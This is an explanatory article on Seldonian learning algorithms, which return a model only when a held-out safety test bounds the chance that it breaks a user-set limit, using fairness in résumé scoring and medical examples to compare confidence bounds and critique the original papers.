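# Constraint guarantees from learning algorithms versus verification by users

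## Why is it hard for a user to keep a trained model within limits?

A constraint guarantee is an assurance built into a machine learning algorithm. The user sets a limit on the model's behavior and chooses a confidence level, and the algorithm returns a model only when the data support, at that level, the conclusion that the model stays within the limit. It is more common to train a model first and check it afterwards. Either way, the concern is that a model can do its main job well and still do something unacceptable, such as underrating applicants of one sex or dosing insulin so that a patient's blood sugar drops too low more often than before.

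A *model* here is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, anything from a formula that predicts a grade from an exam score to a neural network that steers a car. A *learning algorithm* is a procedure that uses recorded examples, called *training data*, to pick a model. Models tend to fit their training data better than new examples, so careful people set some records aside as *held-out data* and test the finished model on those.

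Different people usually design a learning algorithm, train a model with it and put the model to use. For example, researchers write a regression package, a statistician in a personnel department runs it on old job applications, and the firm uses the resulting model to sort new ones. The researchers are the *designer* of the learning algorithm, the statistician is its *user*, and the firm is the *deployer* of the model. The user and deployer may be the same person or organisation. Users vary widely. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, da Silva and colleagues give the examples of a child with a LEGO robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, a scientist analysing research data and a machine-learning researcher building part of the controller of an autonomous vehicle. Of these, only the machine-learning researcher can be expected to know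 much about how the algorithm works.

### The standard approach

Designers nearly always begin in the same way. They fix a *feasible set* Θ, which holds every model under consideration, and an *objective function* f, which gives each model θ a score. The algorithm then searches for

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

A common objective for predicting a number Y from a number X is the negative mean squared error, f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²], where E is the average over the whole population. Computing that average requires knowing the population, so the algorithm instead uses the average over the training examples, which may not be close to it.

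A user who wants to limit a model's behaviour can either remove unacceptable models from the feasible set or penalise them in the objective. Thomas and colleagues argue that both approaches require knowledge the user seldom has, using one of the simplest learning problems as their example.

### The résumé example

In this example, the user is an employer with records of 1,000 past applicants. Each record gives the quality of the résumé (x), the aptitude the person later showed (y), and the person's group (A or B). Both x and y range roughly from −3 to 3. The user wants a line, ŷ = θ₁x + θ₂, that predicts the aptitude of new applicants. New résumés do not state the group, so it cannot be an input.

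What would count as unfair? Thomas and colleagues do not object if predictions for one group are higher on average, because its members may really have higher aptitude. They object when the errors lean one way for A and the other way for B, and they measure this by

d(θ) = E[ŷ − Y | A] − E[ŷ − Y | B],

the average over-prediction in A minus the average over-prediction in B. They offer this as one definition among many.

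They then built a population whose properties they knew but the user would not. Half of the applicants are in group A and half in group B. Aptitude follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise with standard deviation 1. From this population they drew 10,000 separate training sets of 1,000 applicants, fitted an ordinary least-squares line to each, and calculated the true d of every line. The average was −0.67, which is large for a scale six points wide.

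The slope of the best line for predicting aptitude Y from résumé score X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Aptitude has variance 2 across the pooled population, with 1 coming from the spread inside each group and 1 from the group averages lying one unit either side of zero. The noise adds another 1, so X has variance 3. Because the noise is unrelated to aptitude, the covariance of X and Y is just the variance of Y, which is 2. The slope is therefore 2/3, and since X and Y both average zero, the line is ŷ = 2x/3. An average member of A has a résumé score of 1 and an aptitude of 1, but the line predicts 2/3, an error of −1/3. For an average member of B the error is +1/3, so A's error minus B's is −2/3.

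A résumé score is a noisy measure of aptitude, so the line with the smallest squared error pulls every prediction towards the overall average. This lowers predictions for the stronger group and raises them for the weaker one.

A user who noticed the gap would look for a cause, and the usual suspects are all innocent.

- Imbalance in the data is not to blame, because the groups are equal in size.
- Nor is bias in the records. The recorded aptitudes are correct, and future applicants come from the same population as past ones.
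- More data would not help. The derivation above uses the population itself, so −2/3 is what an infinite training set would give.
- Hiding the group from the algorithm does not help either, since the line never had it.

Thomas and colleagues also argue that the choice of a straight line is not responsible for the gap, because 2x/3 is the best of all possible predictors from x. This is a slip. Their derivation replaces the mixture of two normal distributions with a single one, and 2x/3 is only the best linear predictor. The best predictor of any shape is the slightly bent curve x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2). Their conclusion still holds, because the curve leaves a gap of about −0.65, which is hardly better than the line's.

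Using group membership openly, with one line for A and another for B, works in this population. The two lines are (x + 1)/2 and (x − 1)/2, and each has an average error of zero within its group. But the deployer then has to know the group of every new applicant. The user also needs enough data in each group; in a second population that Thomas and colleagues built, separate lines fitted to five people per group gave an average gap of 0.42 over 1,000 runs. The method also works only if errors count in proportion to their size. Someone who minds over-prediction more than under-prediction can end up with an unfair pair of lines however much data there is.

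The gap comes from the training objective, which measures only accuracy. For any line in this example, the gap is d = 2(θ₁ − 1), which is zero only when the slope θ₁ is 1. At that slope the mean squared error is 1, compared with 2/3 for the trained line. To get fairness in this sense, the user would have to give up much of the model's accuracy, and cleaning the data would not change that.

The invented population shows that the usual explanations can all fail at once. It is less persuasive as evidence that users are helpless, because the training records include the group, and anyone who compared average errors would immediately see a gap of 0.67. It is harder to change the model so that the gap is small and to be sure that it is. If a user who wants a gap of at most 0.1 repairs the line and tests it on 1,000 new applicants, 500 from each group, the measured gap has a standard error of about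 0.06. A true gap of 0.1 is then hard to distinguish from no gap.

### What the user must know for each remedy

The most direct fix is a hard constraint, which removes unacceptable models from the feasible set. In the résumé example, limiting the gap to 0.1 means keeping the slope between 0.95 and 1.05, but calculating that range requires the true group averages, and the user has only a sample. The problem is much harder for larger models. Nobody can list the settings of a neural network under which a robot will never injure someone. Hard constraints work where the knowledge exists, and control engineers use them to keep a system out of states they already know to be dangerous. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn rules for making a series of decisions, guarantee that the rules they learn will be in a "safe" set. Thomas had proposed one in 2013, and he and his co-authors concede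 that it does not address where the safe set comes from.

**Penalties.** A softer course is to leave the feasible set alone and subtract something from the objective when the model misbehaves:

f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|.

Here MSE is the mean squared error and λ is a weight that the user picks. If λ is too small, the algorithm in effect ignores the gap, and if it is too large, the algorithm ignores accuracy. When Thomas and colleagues simulated the résumé problem with many values of λ, averaging over 1,000 training sets, they needed λ ≈ 4.9 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. A user could not have found λ this way, because the simulation used far more data than a user would have. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that at half the right weight the gap stays well above 0.1, and at double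 the weight the predictions are needlessly poor.

The weight of 4.9 should be treated with some caution, because it does not match the formula as printed. Solved exactly for the population described, that formula gives a gap of 2(1 − λ)/3 for λ below 1, which reaches 0.1 at λ = 0.85. Perhaps the simulation scaled the two terms differently. The argument holds with either number. If anything, the mismatch supports it, because a weight of this kind sets how much squared error to accept for a smaller difference in average error, and its value is meaningful only for a particular objective and population. Even under the printed formula, a user who guessed half the right value would be left with a gap of 0.38. A limit such as "at most 0.1" is easier to choose because it is in the same units as the predictions.

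Even with the right λ, a small, unlucky sample can lead the algorithm to choose a line whose gap is zero in the training data but large in the population.

Competent users try several weights, measure the gap on held-out data and keep the model that passes. This is reasonable practice, but it is the extra data analysis that Thomas and colleagues think too much to ask of a non-specialist. Testing several models on the same data also makes a false pass more likely. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) points out that if a test wrongly passes a bad candidate with probability δ, and someone runs it on two candidates with the same data, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 2δ. The chance can be much higher for a user who tries twenty weights, and the user may not realise it.

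Multiobjective methods don't require choosing a weight λ in advance. They compute the Pareto frontier, which is the whole range of best available trade-offs between accuracy and the gap. Someone still has to pick a point on the frontier, which amounts to choosing λ later.

Often no model avoids harm with certainty, so the user limits the probability of harm instead. Charnes and Cooper formalized this in 1959 as the chance-constrained program, in which the user requires Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. Here W stands for whatever the model will meet in use, g is above zero when harm results, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The user must know the distribution of W. For a robot, that means knowing how likely each environment is. For the résumé line, it means knowing how scores, aptitudes and groups are related among applicants, and a user who knew that would have little need to learn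 from data. Later variants require less: a family of distributions that contains the true one, or a way to draw samples from it. But most of them also require a convex objective and a convex feasible set. As of 2019, Thomas and colleagues knew of none that could handle the résumé problem as stated.

In robust optimisation, the user names a set of possible environments, and the algorithm looks for a model that performs tolerably in all of them. Most such methods perform poorly unless the user can name a small set that very probably contains the real environment, which again requires detailed knowledge of the problem. These methods must also still balance accuracy against the gap, so they need λ again, as noted in the 2017 version. Related risk-sensitive methods penalise a model for erratic results or for poor performance in the worst cases. They require little special knowledge, but the user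 cannot specify which behaviour to avoid, so an employer worried about group B has no way to express that concern.

### Moving the work to the designer

Thomas and colleagues therefore propose shifting this work from the user to the algorithm and its designer. The user should specify what counts as unacceptable and how much risk of it is tolerable. The algorithm should then determine which models are acceptable, accounting for random variation in the sample. The designer has to build the algorithm so that it does this reliably, which they acknowledge makes the designer's job harder. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

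The group's project page, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, argues that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how a better algorithm could have let the user prevent it, instead of asking "what did the user do wrong when applying our ML algorithms?" It argues that such failures are too frequent for a few irresponsible users to be the root cause. That is fair, but failures would also be frequent if many users and deployers had the means to prevent them and little reason to do so, and a better algorithm would not change that. The 2019 paper makes a narrower claim, presenting the framework as a remedy for cases where users had no effective way to specify and constrain bad behaviour, and expressly excluding behaviour that the user never thought of.

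The idea came out of online advertising. A company that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor already has a working rule for doing so, called a *policy*. Switching to a worse one would lose it clicks and customers, so it wants evidence before it switches. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a way to judge a new policy without running it. The method uses data collected under old policies to compute a figure that the new policy's performance very probably exceeds. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, from the same year, builds a learning algorithm around that bound. The user picks a minimum performance and a probability δ. The algorithm returns either a policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. Thomas and colleagues stressed that none of its settings needed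 expert tuning, and they tested it on two textbook problems and on data from a Fortune 20 company. It needed more computation and more data than ordinary methods.

The paper gave 2δ as the maximum risk when someone runs the algorithm k times. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. At δ = 0.05, ten runs can carry a risk of up to one half, so the number of times a user runs the algorithm matters a good deal.

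The 2015 algorithm could rule out only one kind of bad behaviour, a drop in performance. That is enough for an advertiser, but not for someone whose concern conflicts with performance, as fairness does in the résumé example. The 2017 and 2019 papers let users supply their own measure of harm and extended the approach from decision policies to ordinary prediction. The narrower version is still in use. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving system that adopts a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance, computed from test data, exceeds the estimated performance of the current one.

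## What exactly does the algorithm promise?

A Seldonian algorithm returns either a model or the answer "No Solution Found" (NSF). Its guarantee applies to the procedure that produces the model, rather than to the particular model returned.

### The formal statement

Thomas and colleagues write the designer's task as a search over algorithms:

arg max f(a), over all a in 𝒜, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

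They call this a *Seldonian optimisation problem*. Its symbols are:

- D, the training data. This means the whole set (all 1,000 past applicants in the résumé example), not one record.
- a, a learning algorithm, seen as a function that turns data into a model. The model that comes out is a(D).
- 𝒜, the set of algorithms the designer considers.
- f, a score for algorithms, such as how accurate their models are on average.
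- gᵢ, the constraint function for limit number i. It gives each model θ a number, which is zero or below when the model respects the limit.
- δᵢ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks limit i.
- n, the number of limits.

Here f scores algorithms, whereas the standard objective scores models, and the designer does the search before any user is involved. The designer chooses f, 𝒜, what D contains and which kinds of g the algorithm can handle. The user later picks a g of one of those kinds and a δ. Finding the highest-scoring algorithm that satisfies all n inequalities is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues count any algorithm that satisfies them as Seldonian, however low its score.

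The inequality does not require the algorithm to return a solution, so a useless algorithm can satisfy it. NSF is a permitted output, and the 2019 paper sets g(NSF) ≤ 0, so a refusal never violates a constraint. (In the 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues printed g(NSF) > 0, which must be a mistake because it would make every refusal a violation.) An algorithm that always returns NSF therefore satisfies every constraint at every δ, and only a poor score f counts against it.

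With a single limit the condition is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

An employer who wants the gap between the groups' average errors to be at most 0.1 would set g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1 and perhaps δ = 0.05. In the invented population of the résumé example, a line with slope 0.97 is acceptable because its gap is 0.06 and g = −0.04, but a line with slope 0.9 is unacceptable because its gap is 0.2 and g = 0.1. The employer has to define g but does not have to know these values.

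### Where the probability comes from

The training data, D, are the only source of randomness in the condition. If the algorithm itself uses random numbers, Thomas and colleagues count them as part of D. A line with slope 0.9 always breaks the employer's limit. Whether the algorithm returns that line depends on chance, because a different thousand applicants would have led to a different line.

The guarantee means that if the employer collected thousands of separate training sets from the same population and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would produce a line with a gap above 0.1. Statisticians interpret a 95% confidence interval the same way. The 95% is a property of the method, and any particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

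The condition holds for any amount of data, so with ten records the algorithm should nearly always return NSF. But the condition covers only the population the data came from, since the averages inside g refer to that population. It also limits how often violations occur, not how large they are. A returned line with a gap of 0.11 and one with a gap of 2 count equally as failures.

The limit may itself be a probability. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. A user might require the network to miss at most 0.1% of malignant tumours, so g(θ) is the miss rate of network θ minus 0.001. The 0.1% limits one fixed network's miss rate across patients, while δ limits the probability, across possible training sets, that the algorithm returns a network exceeding that rate. With δ = 0.05, a hospital that runs the algorithm has at most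 a 5% chance of ending up with a network that misses more than one malignant tumour in a thousand.

In the 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues use this distinction to separate their proposal from chance-constrained programs, which limit the probability that a given model causes harm. A Seldonian algorithm limits the probability that it returns a model whose probability of harm is too high. Data can keep the probability of returning such a model small even if nobody learns the exact miss rate of any network.

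The two numbers also differ in how much data it takes to tighten them. Suppose a finished network classifies a fresh batch of malignant tumours without a single miss. Concluding with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 0.1% requires 2,995 tumours, because a network with a true miss rate of 0.1% would classify that many without a miss just under 5% of the time. Halving the permitted miss rate doubles the number of tumours, while cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises it by only about half, to 4,603. A stricter δ therefore usually takes less additional data than a stricter limit, but it doesn't reduce the number of tumours missed by a network that already meets the limit.

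### Why not attach the probability to the model?

Most people would prefer a guarantee of the form "this model is safe with probability 95%". Thomas and colleagues considered two ways to require this and rejected both.

Let S be the set of safe models. Any fixed model θ is either in S or outside it, so Pr(θ ∈ S) is always 0 or 1. For any δ below 1, requiring Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ of every model θ that the algorithm may choose is therefore the same as requiring the algorithm to choose a model from S. This is the hard constraint of the previous section, and the user does not know S.

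Alternatively, the algorithm could use a degree of belief. It would consider only models for which B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ, where B measures how strongly the data support θ being safe, and return the best-scoring one. Trying several penalty weights by hand is roughly equivalent. Thomas and colleagues object that the set of permitted models then changes with the data, even though the designer's aims stay the same. Their more serious objection is that the procedure can return unsafe models most of the time.

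Choosing among many models raises the risk of returning an unsafe one. Suppose each unsafe model has a probability δ of looking safe by luck. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With |Θ| models to choose from, the probability of returning an unsafe one can therefore be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}.

If δ = 0.05 and all the candidates are unsafe, the risk of returning an unsafe model is 5% with one candidate. With ten, the risk is at most 50%, and it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, if the candidates pass independently of each other. With twenty, the upper bound is 100% and the risk under independence is 64%. Adding safe models to the twenty may not lower the risk, because the algorithm picks the best scorer among those that pass, and unsafe models tend to score higher where meeting the limit reduces accuracy,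 as it does in the résumé example.

The ceiling exaggerates the danger for some families of models. There are infinitely many straight lines, so the formula gives a risk of 1. But lines with slopes of 0.900 and 0.901 pass or fail on almost the same data sets, so they hardly count as two separate chances. The actual risk depends on how many substantially different models the algorithm can try.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in deciding how far an agent may depart from a policy already known to be safe. The paper points out that the natural approach, estimating the risk of each new policy and taking the boldest one that looks safe, favours policies whose estimated risk is too low. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*, and it occurs even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose twenty lines all have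 a true gap of 0.2, and a user measures each with an independent error of about 0.06. The smallest of the twenty measurements will average about 0.09, which is under the employer's limit.

The Seldonian condition avoids the problem by applying the probability to a(D), the model the algorithm returns after selection. An algorithm may consider a million models as long as its output breaks the limit in at most a fraction δ of runs. One way to achieve this is to choose a single candidate first, then run a safety test on it using data that wasn't used to choose it.

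### How many of the returned models are bad?

To explain the condition, Thomas and colleagues write that over many training sets, one would expect at most roughly 100δ% of the resulting models to behave badly. This is true only if NSF counts as a model. The share of bad models among those that users receive can be far higher.

Suppose a clinic runs such an algorithm once for each of 1,000 patients, looking for a better insulin dosing rule, and keeps the doctor's existing rule whenever the algorithm returns NSF. Suppose also that 90% of the candidate rules are unsafe, that an unsafe candidate passes the safety test 5% of the time, and that a safe one passes 30% of the time.

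| | Candidates | Pass and reach the patient | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Safe | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 925 |

The algorithm returns an unsafe rule in 45 of 1,000 runs, or 4.5%, which is within the promised limit of δ = 0.05. Yet 45 of the 75 patients who get a new rule, or 60%, get an unsafe one. The same pattern occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even though the test seldom errs on a healthy person.

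If the algorithm returns a model in a fraction r of runs, at most δ/r of the returned models are bad. With δ = 5%, that limit is under 6% when r is 90%, but 67% at the clinic's 7.5%, which is too weak to be much of a guarantee. A user who sees only one run does not know r, and so cannot tell from δ alone how far to trust the model. Anyone who publishes a failure rate for such an algorithm should also publish how often it returns NSF.

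The clinic's numbers are pessimistic, though. If the test statistic is roughly normal, an unsafe candidate passes 5% of the time only when it is barely over the limit. A candidate one full standard error over the limit passes about 0.4% of the time, and one two standard errors over passes about 0.01% of the time. A safe candidate that passes only 30% of the time is about 1.1 standard errors inside the limit. The candidates in the example are therefore so close to the limit that the data cannot separate the safe from the unsafe, and most of the 45 unsafe rules would exceed it by a small fraction of a standard error. With a small data set, a standard error can still be a large amount of harm.

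### Several limits at once

The formal statement gives each limit its own probability, and Thomas and colleagues stress that each inequality holds separately. If a user sets five limits at δ = 0.05, each limit will be broken in at most 5% of runs. These failures might fall in different runs, so the condition by itself allows up to 25% of runs to return a model that breaks at least one limit.

A user who cares about all the limits together can combine them into one. The 2017 version uses a constraint function that equals 0 when the model meets both of two limits and 1 otherwise. Taking the larger of the two g values also works, and it preserves how far the model is from the boundary. The user can instead divide δ among the limits. Thomas and colleagues treat "the gap is at most 0.1 in either direction" as two limits, one for each direction, and give each δ/2.

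Dividing δ is more cautious than this case requires. A gap cannot be both above 0.1 and below −0.1, so an unsafe line is returned only if the bound on the side it violates is wrong, and each side could have kept the full δ. The same reasoning covers any algorithm that picks one candidate and returns it only if it passes every test. A model that breaks limit 3 must pass the test for limit 3 to be returned, which happens with probability at most δ₃, whatever the other tests show. The chance of returning a model that breaks any limit is therefore at most the largest of the δᵢ. The 25% risk above can arise only with algorithms that work in some other way.

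### Other kinds of guarantee

*PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct") is the standard theory of when an algorithm can learn from examples, and Thomas and colleagues call their guarantee similar to it in spirit. In both, the probability is over the random draw of the data. A typical PAC theorem specifies a number of examples m and states that, with at least m examples, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a model whose error is within ε of the best available. PAC theorems bound prediction error, whereas a Seldonian user can choose a different quantity. Unlike the Seldonian condition, PAC theorems also require the algorithm to return a good model once it has enough examples, so an algorithm that always returned NSF would fail all of them.

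Other methods give guarantees about an average. The conformal methods that Prinster and colleagues build on, which use calibration data to adjust a setting of a finished model, typically guarantee E[loss] ≤ α, where α is the user's tolerance and the average is over both the calibration data and the next case. Prinster and colleagues compare this with the Seldonian guarantee and conclude that neither is always stronger. They describe high-probability bounds as more conservative but protective against the worst outcomes, and bounds on the average as tighter but allowing occasional violations.

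A simple calculation supports the first half of that claim and qualifies the second. Suppose the loss is 1 when the model harms someone and 0 otherwise, and α is 5%. An algorithm whose models harm nobody in half of all runs and 10% of people in the other half meets a guarantee that the average loss is at most α, but it breaks a limit of "harm at most 5% of people" in half of its runs. A Seldonian algorithm with that limit and δ = 0.05 may produce models that harm 5% of people in 95% of runs and everyone in the remaining 5%, for an average of 9.75%. The high-probability guarantee limits how often models exceed the 5% limit, but not by how much.

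Either kind of promise can substitute for the other if the user asks for a stricter version of it. A user who wants at most a 5% chance that the harm rate exceeds 5% could ask for an average harm rate of at most 0.25%. Harm rates are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, one that averages at most 0.25% across runs has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5%.

A worst-case guarantee is a claim, with no probability involved, that the model behaves acceptably for every input in some set. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of networks that keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. Engineers can check the input-output behaviour of these networks by formal proof. Such proofs are hard to scale to large models, and they rest on assumptions about the environment.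 They also require a property that someone can write down exactly, which rules out much of what people care about.

Thomas and colleagues also mention a weaker promise for users with too little data for a stronger one. The algorithm would return a model unless the available data showed, with high confidence, that it breaks the limit, so nobody could later use those data to prove negligence. This reverses the burden of proof. With a limit of 0.1 and a measurement error of 0.06, a Seldonian test at 95% confidence accepts a model only if its measured gap is practically zero. The weaker rule would accept any measured gap up to about 0.2. Thomas and colleagues do not pursue it because they find such guarantees unsatisfying. They are right, because the rule protects whoever trained the model better than it protects the applicants.

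### Which promise for which harm?

A guarantee on the average suits harms that are small, frequent and additive. In the protein-design task that Prinster and colleagues study, the agent proposes sequences, some of which cannot be made. Each failure wastes one evaluation, so a laboratory can plan for an average failure rate.

Averages over training sets are less useful when the harm comes from the model as a whole and lasts as long as the model is in service. Every applicant in the disadvantaged group is scored by the same tilted line, even if other training sets would have given better ones. The high-probability promise fits this case, with a δ that reflects how widely the deployer will use the model. *Science of Safe AI* notes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars with the same fault in their decision-making. At δ = 0.05, a thousand separately trained models will include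 at most about 50 bad ones on average, while one model copied into a thousand cars has up to a 5% chance of making all thousand bad. The expected number of bad cars is the same, but few people would regard the two risks as equal, and the fleet needs a much smaller δ.

A limit on a failure rate is the wrong tool for harm that must not happen even once. The workshop report warns that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events. In the tumour example, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases is a hundred times rarer than the 0.1% limit allows, and a test on 3,000 cases would probably miss it. A worst-case proof is better when the dangerous behaviour can be defined exactly and the model is small enough. However, the report also warns that overestimating the worst case can make a design so conservative that it is less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely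 to be hit from behind.

Guarantees should cover only some harms. Thomas and colleagues intend their constraints for behaviour that nobody can rule out with certainty, but that must be avoided ahead of every other aim. Dangerously low blood sugar in diabetes treatment is an example, because it sharply raises the risk of death within five years. High insulin doses also do some damage over time, but far less, and a patient may reasonably accept a little more insulin for better control of blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues would therefore put the insulin dose in the objective, where the algorithm can trade it against other aims.

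## How does a learning algorithm keep that promise?

Most Seldonian algorithms choose a single model using one part of the data and then test it on the rest. One example is *non-discriminatory linear regression* (NDLR), which Thomas and colleagues designed for problems like the employer's in the résumé example. The user supplies the data D, the largest acceptable gap ε between the groups' average errors, the failure probability δ, and a number b for how widely the errors can range. NDLR then takes four steps:

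1. Split D into D₁, with 20% of the records, and D₂, with the other 80%.
2. Use D₁ to choose one line, the *candidate model*, that predicts well and looks likely to pass the next step.
3. Run the *safety test*, which uses D₂ to compute an upper bound on the candidate's gap that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most ε. Otherwise return NSF.

To compute the bound, NDLR pairs members of group A in D₂ with members of group B and subtracts one prediction error from the other. The average of these differences estimates the gap d. NDLR bounds both the average and its negative, each at δ/2, and keeps the larger bound.

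The same steps work for much larger models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train language models with up to three billion parameters. The candidate is a model trained to give helpful answers. In the safety test, it answers the prompts in D₂, and a second network, the cost model, scores each answer for harmfulness. The constraint function g is the average score minus the user's tolerance. The guarantee therefore applies to the cost model's scores, and it limits real harm only to the extent that those scores reflect it.

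### Why the test works for any candidate

Write U(θ, D₂) for the upper bound that the safety test computes for model θ. The designer picks a formula for U such that, for any fixed model,

Pr(g(θ) ≤ U(θ, D₂)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm breaks the user's limit only if it returns a candidate θc for which g(θc) is above zero. It returns θc only if the bound U(θc, D₂) is zero or below. A violation therefore requires U(θc, D₂) < g(θc), which means the bound was too low.

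Now hold D₁ fixed. This fixes the candidate too, while D₂ is still an ordinary random sample, so the bound is too low with probability at most δ. That is true whatever D₁ contains, so it is also true on average over all possible D₁, and

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ.

The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm found the candidate. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* explains that any method will work as long as it doesn't use D₂. A poor method leads to more refusals, because its candidates keep failing, but it doesn't raise the risk above δ. For example, one variant of NDLR adds a penalty with weight λ to the objective in step 2. Even if the user sets λ too low, the algorithm returns an unfair line in at most a fraction δ of runs.

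The proof needs D₁ and D₂ to be independent so that holding D₁ fixed doesn't change the distribution of D₂. If the candidate also depended on D₂, fixing the candidate would change that distribution, and the bound could be too low far more often. In the extreme case, a neural network that had memorised every tumour in D₂ would make no mistakes there but might make any number elsewhere. A less obvious leak occurs when D₁ and D₂ contain scans of the same patient. The usual formulas for U also require the records within D₂ to be independent of each other, so 1,000 scans from 100 patients don't count as 1,000 cases.

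### How much data the bound needs

NDLR uses *Hoeffding's inequality*. For m independent values that lie in an interval of width b, it gives the upper bound

U = average + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

This holds for any distribution of values within the interval. The main alternative comes from *Student's t-test*:

U = average + t × s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the sample, and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. This bound holds exactly only if the average is normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples by the central limit theorem.

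Suppose a hospital will accept a network that misses at most 10% of malignant tumours, with δ = 0.05. D₂ contains 1,000 malignant tumours, and the candidate misses 80 of them, or 8%. Each tumour contributes a 1 if the network misses it and a 0 if not, so b = 1. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln 20 / 2000), or 3.9 percentage points. The bound is 11.9%, which is above the 10% limit, so the algorithm returns NSF. The hospital would need 3,745 malignant tumours to reduce the margin to 2 points.

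With the t bound, s is 0.27 and the margin is only 1.4 points. The bound is 9.4%, so the algorithm returns the network.

The two margins differ because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values. It has to allow for the largest standard deviation possible for values between 0 and 1, which is 0.5, even when the sample's standard deviation is 0.27. Thomas and colleagues suggest Maurer and Pontil's *empirical Bernstein bound* as an improvement. It also uses the sample's standard deviation, and it still holds for any distribution in the interval.

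For a miss rate, a better option is the method Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which needs no approximation. If the tumours are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, whatever the network is like. The upper bound is the highest miss rate at which 80 or fewer misses in 1,000 would happen at least 5% of the time. This bound is 9.6%, so the network passes.

| Bound | Assumption, besides independent records | Upper bound with 1,000 tumours | Tumours needed to pass at 8% |
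|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Values lie in a known range | 11.9% | 3,745 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Values lie in a known range | 11.2% | about 2,130 |
| Exact binomial | Each value is 0 or 1 | 9.6% | about 640 |
| Student's t | The average is normally distributed | 9.4% | about 500 |

Out of 1,000 tumours, a network can miss at most 61 and still pass with Hoeffding's inequality, 84 with the exact bound and 85 with the t bound. The exact guarantee therefore allows one fewer miss than the t bound's approximate one. A network just over the 10% limit passes slightly less than 5% of the time with the exact bound and about 6% of the time with the t bound. The choice of bound matters much more for a good network. One with a true miss rate of 8% passes the exact test about 70% of the time and the Hoeffding test about 1% of the time.

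Thomas and colleagues warn that algorithms with strict guarantees may need an impractical amount of data, because inequalities such as Hoeffding's have to hold for every distribution. The warning doesn't apply to a limit on a single rate, and a designer who uses Hoeffding's inequality there wastes most of the data.

It does apply to averages of quantities whose distribution nobody knows, such as the employer's prediction errors. If aptitudes and predictions all lie between −3 and 3, an error lies between −6 and 6, and the difference between two errors lies between −12 and 12, so b is 24. Even with a measured gap of zero, getting the bound down to 0.1 takes about 106,000 pairs of applicants. Those pairs come from D₂, which is 80% of the data, so the employer needs about 266,000 applicants in all. With the t bound, the employer would need about 770 pairs, or 1,900 applicants in all.

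A user could also easily set b incorrectly. Thomas and colleagues' pseudocode describes it as the range of the prediction errors, but the formula needs the range of the *difference* between two errors, which can be twice as wide. A user who took the description literally would enter 12, and the margin would be half of what the guarantee requires.

### Strict and approximate guarantees

Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian only if its guarantee holds without such approximations. If the guarantee relies on an assumption that is reasonable but not quite true, such as a normally distributed average, they call the algorithm *quasi-Seldonian*. NDLR is Seldonian. Its t-based version, QNDLR, is quasi-Seldonian, as are algorithms that use bootstrap bounds, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data.

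They defend the approximate kind by pointing out that scientists routinely rely on t-tests, including in high-risk medical research. That defence is fair for the hospital's 10% limit, where the t bound's real failure rate is about 6%, but poor for rare events. Suppose the limit is 1% and D₂ contains only 100 malignant tumours. If the network misses none of them, both the average and s are zero, so the t bound is zero and the network passes. A network that misses 2% of tumours, twice the limit, would pass this way 13% of the time, although the promised failure rate was 5%. The exact binomial bound for no misses in 100 is 3.0%, which is above the limit, so an algorithm using it would return NSF.

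A user who sees only "δ = 0.05" can't tell which kind of guarantee the algorithm gives, so Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state their assumptions. They also object to calling a t-based algorithm Seldonian "for problems where the average is normally distributed", because in real problems the average is never exactly normal. The group follows its own rule in a tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit, its free software for building such algorithms, by describing the t-based examples as technically quasi-Seldonian.

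### Choosing a candidate that will pass

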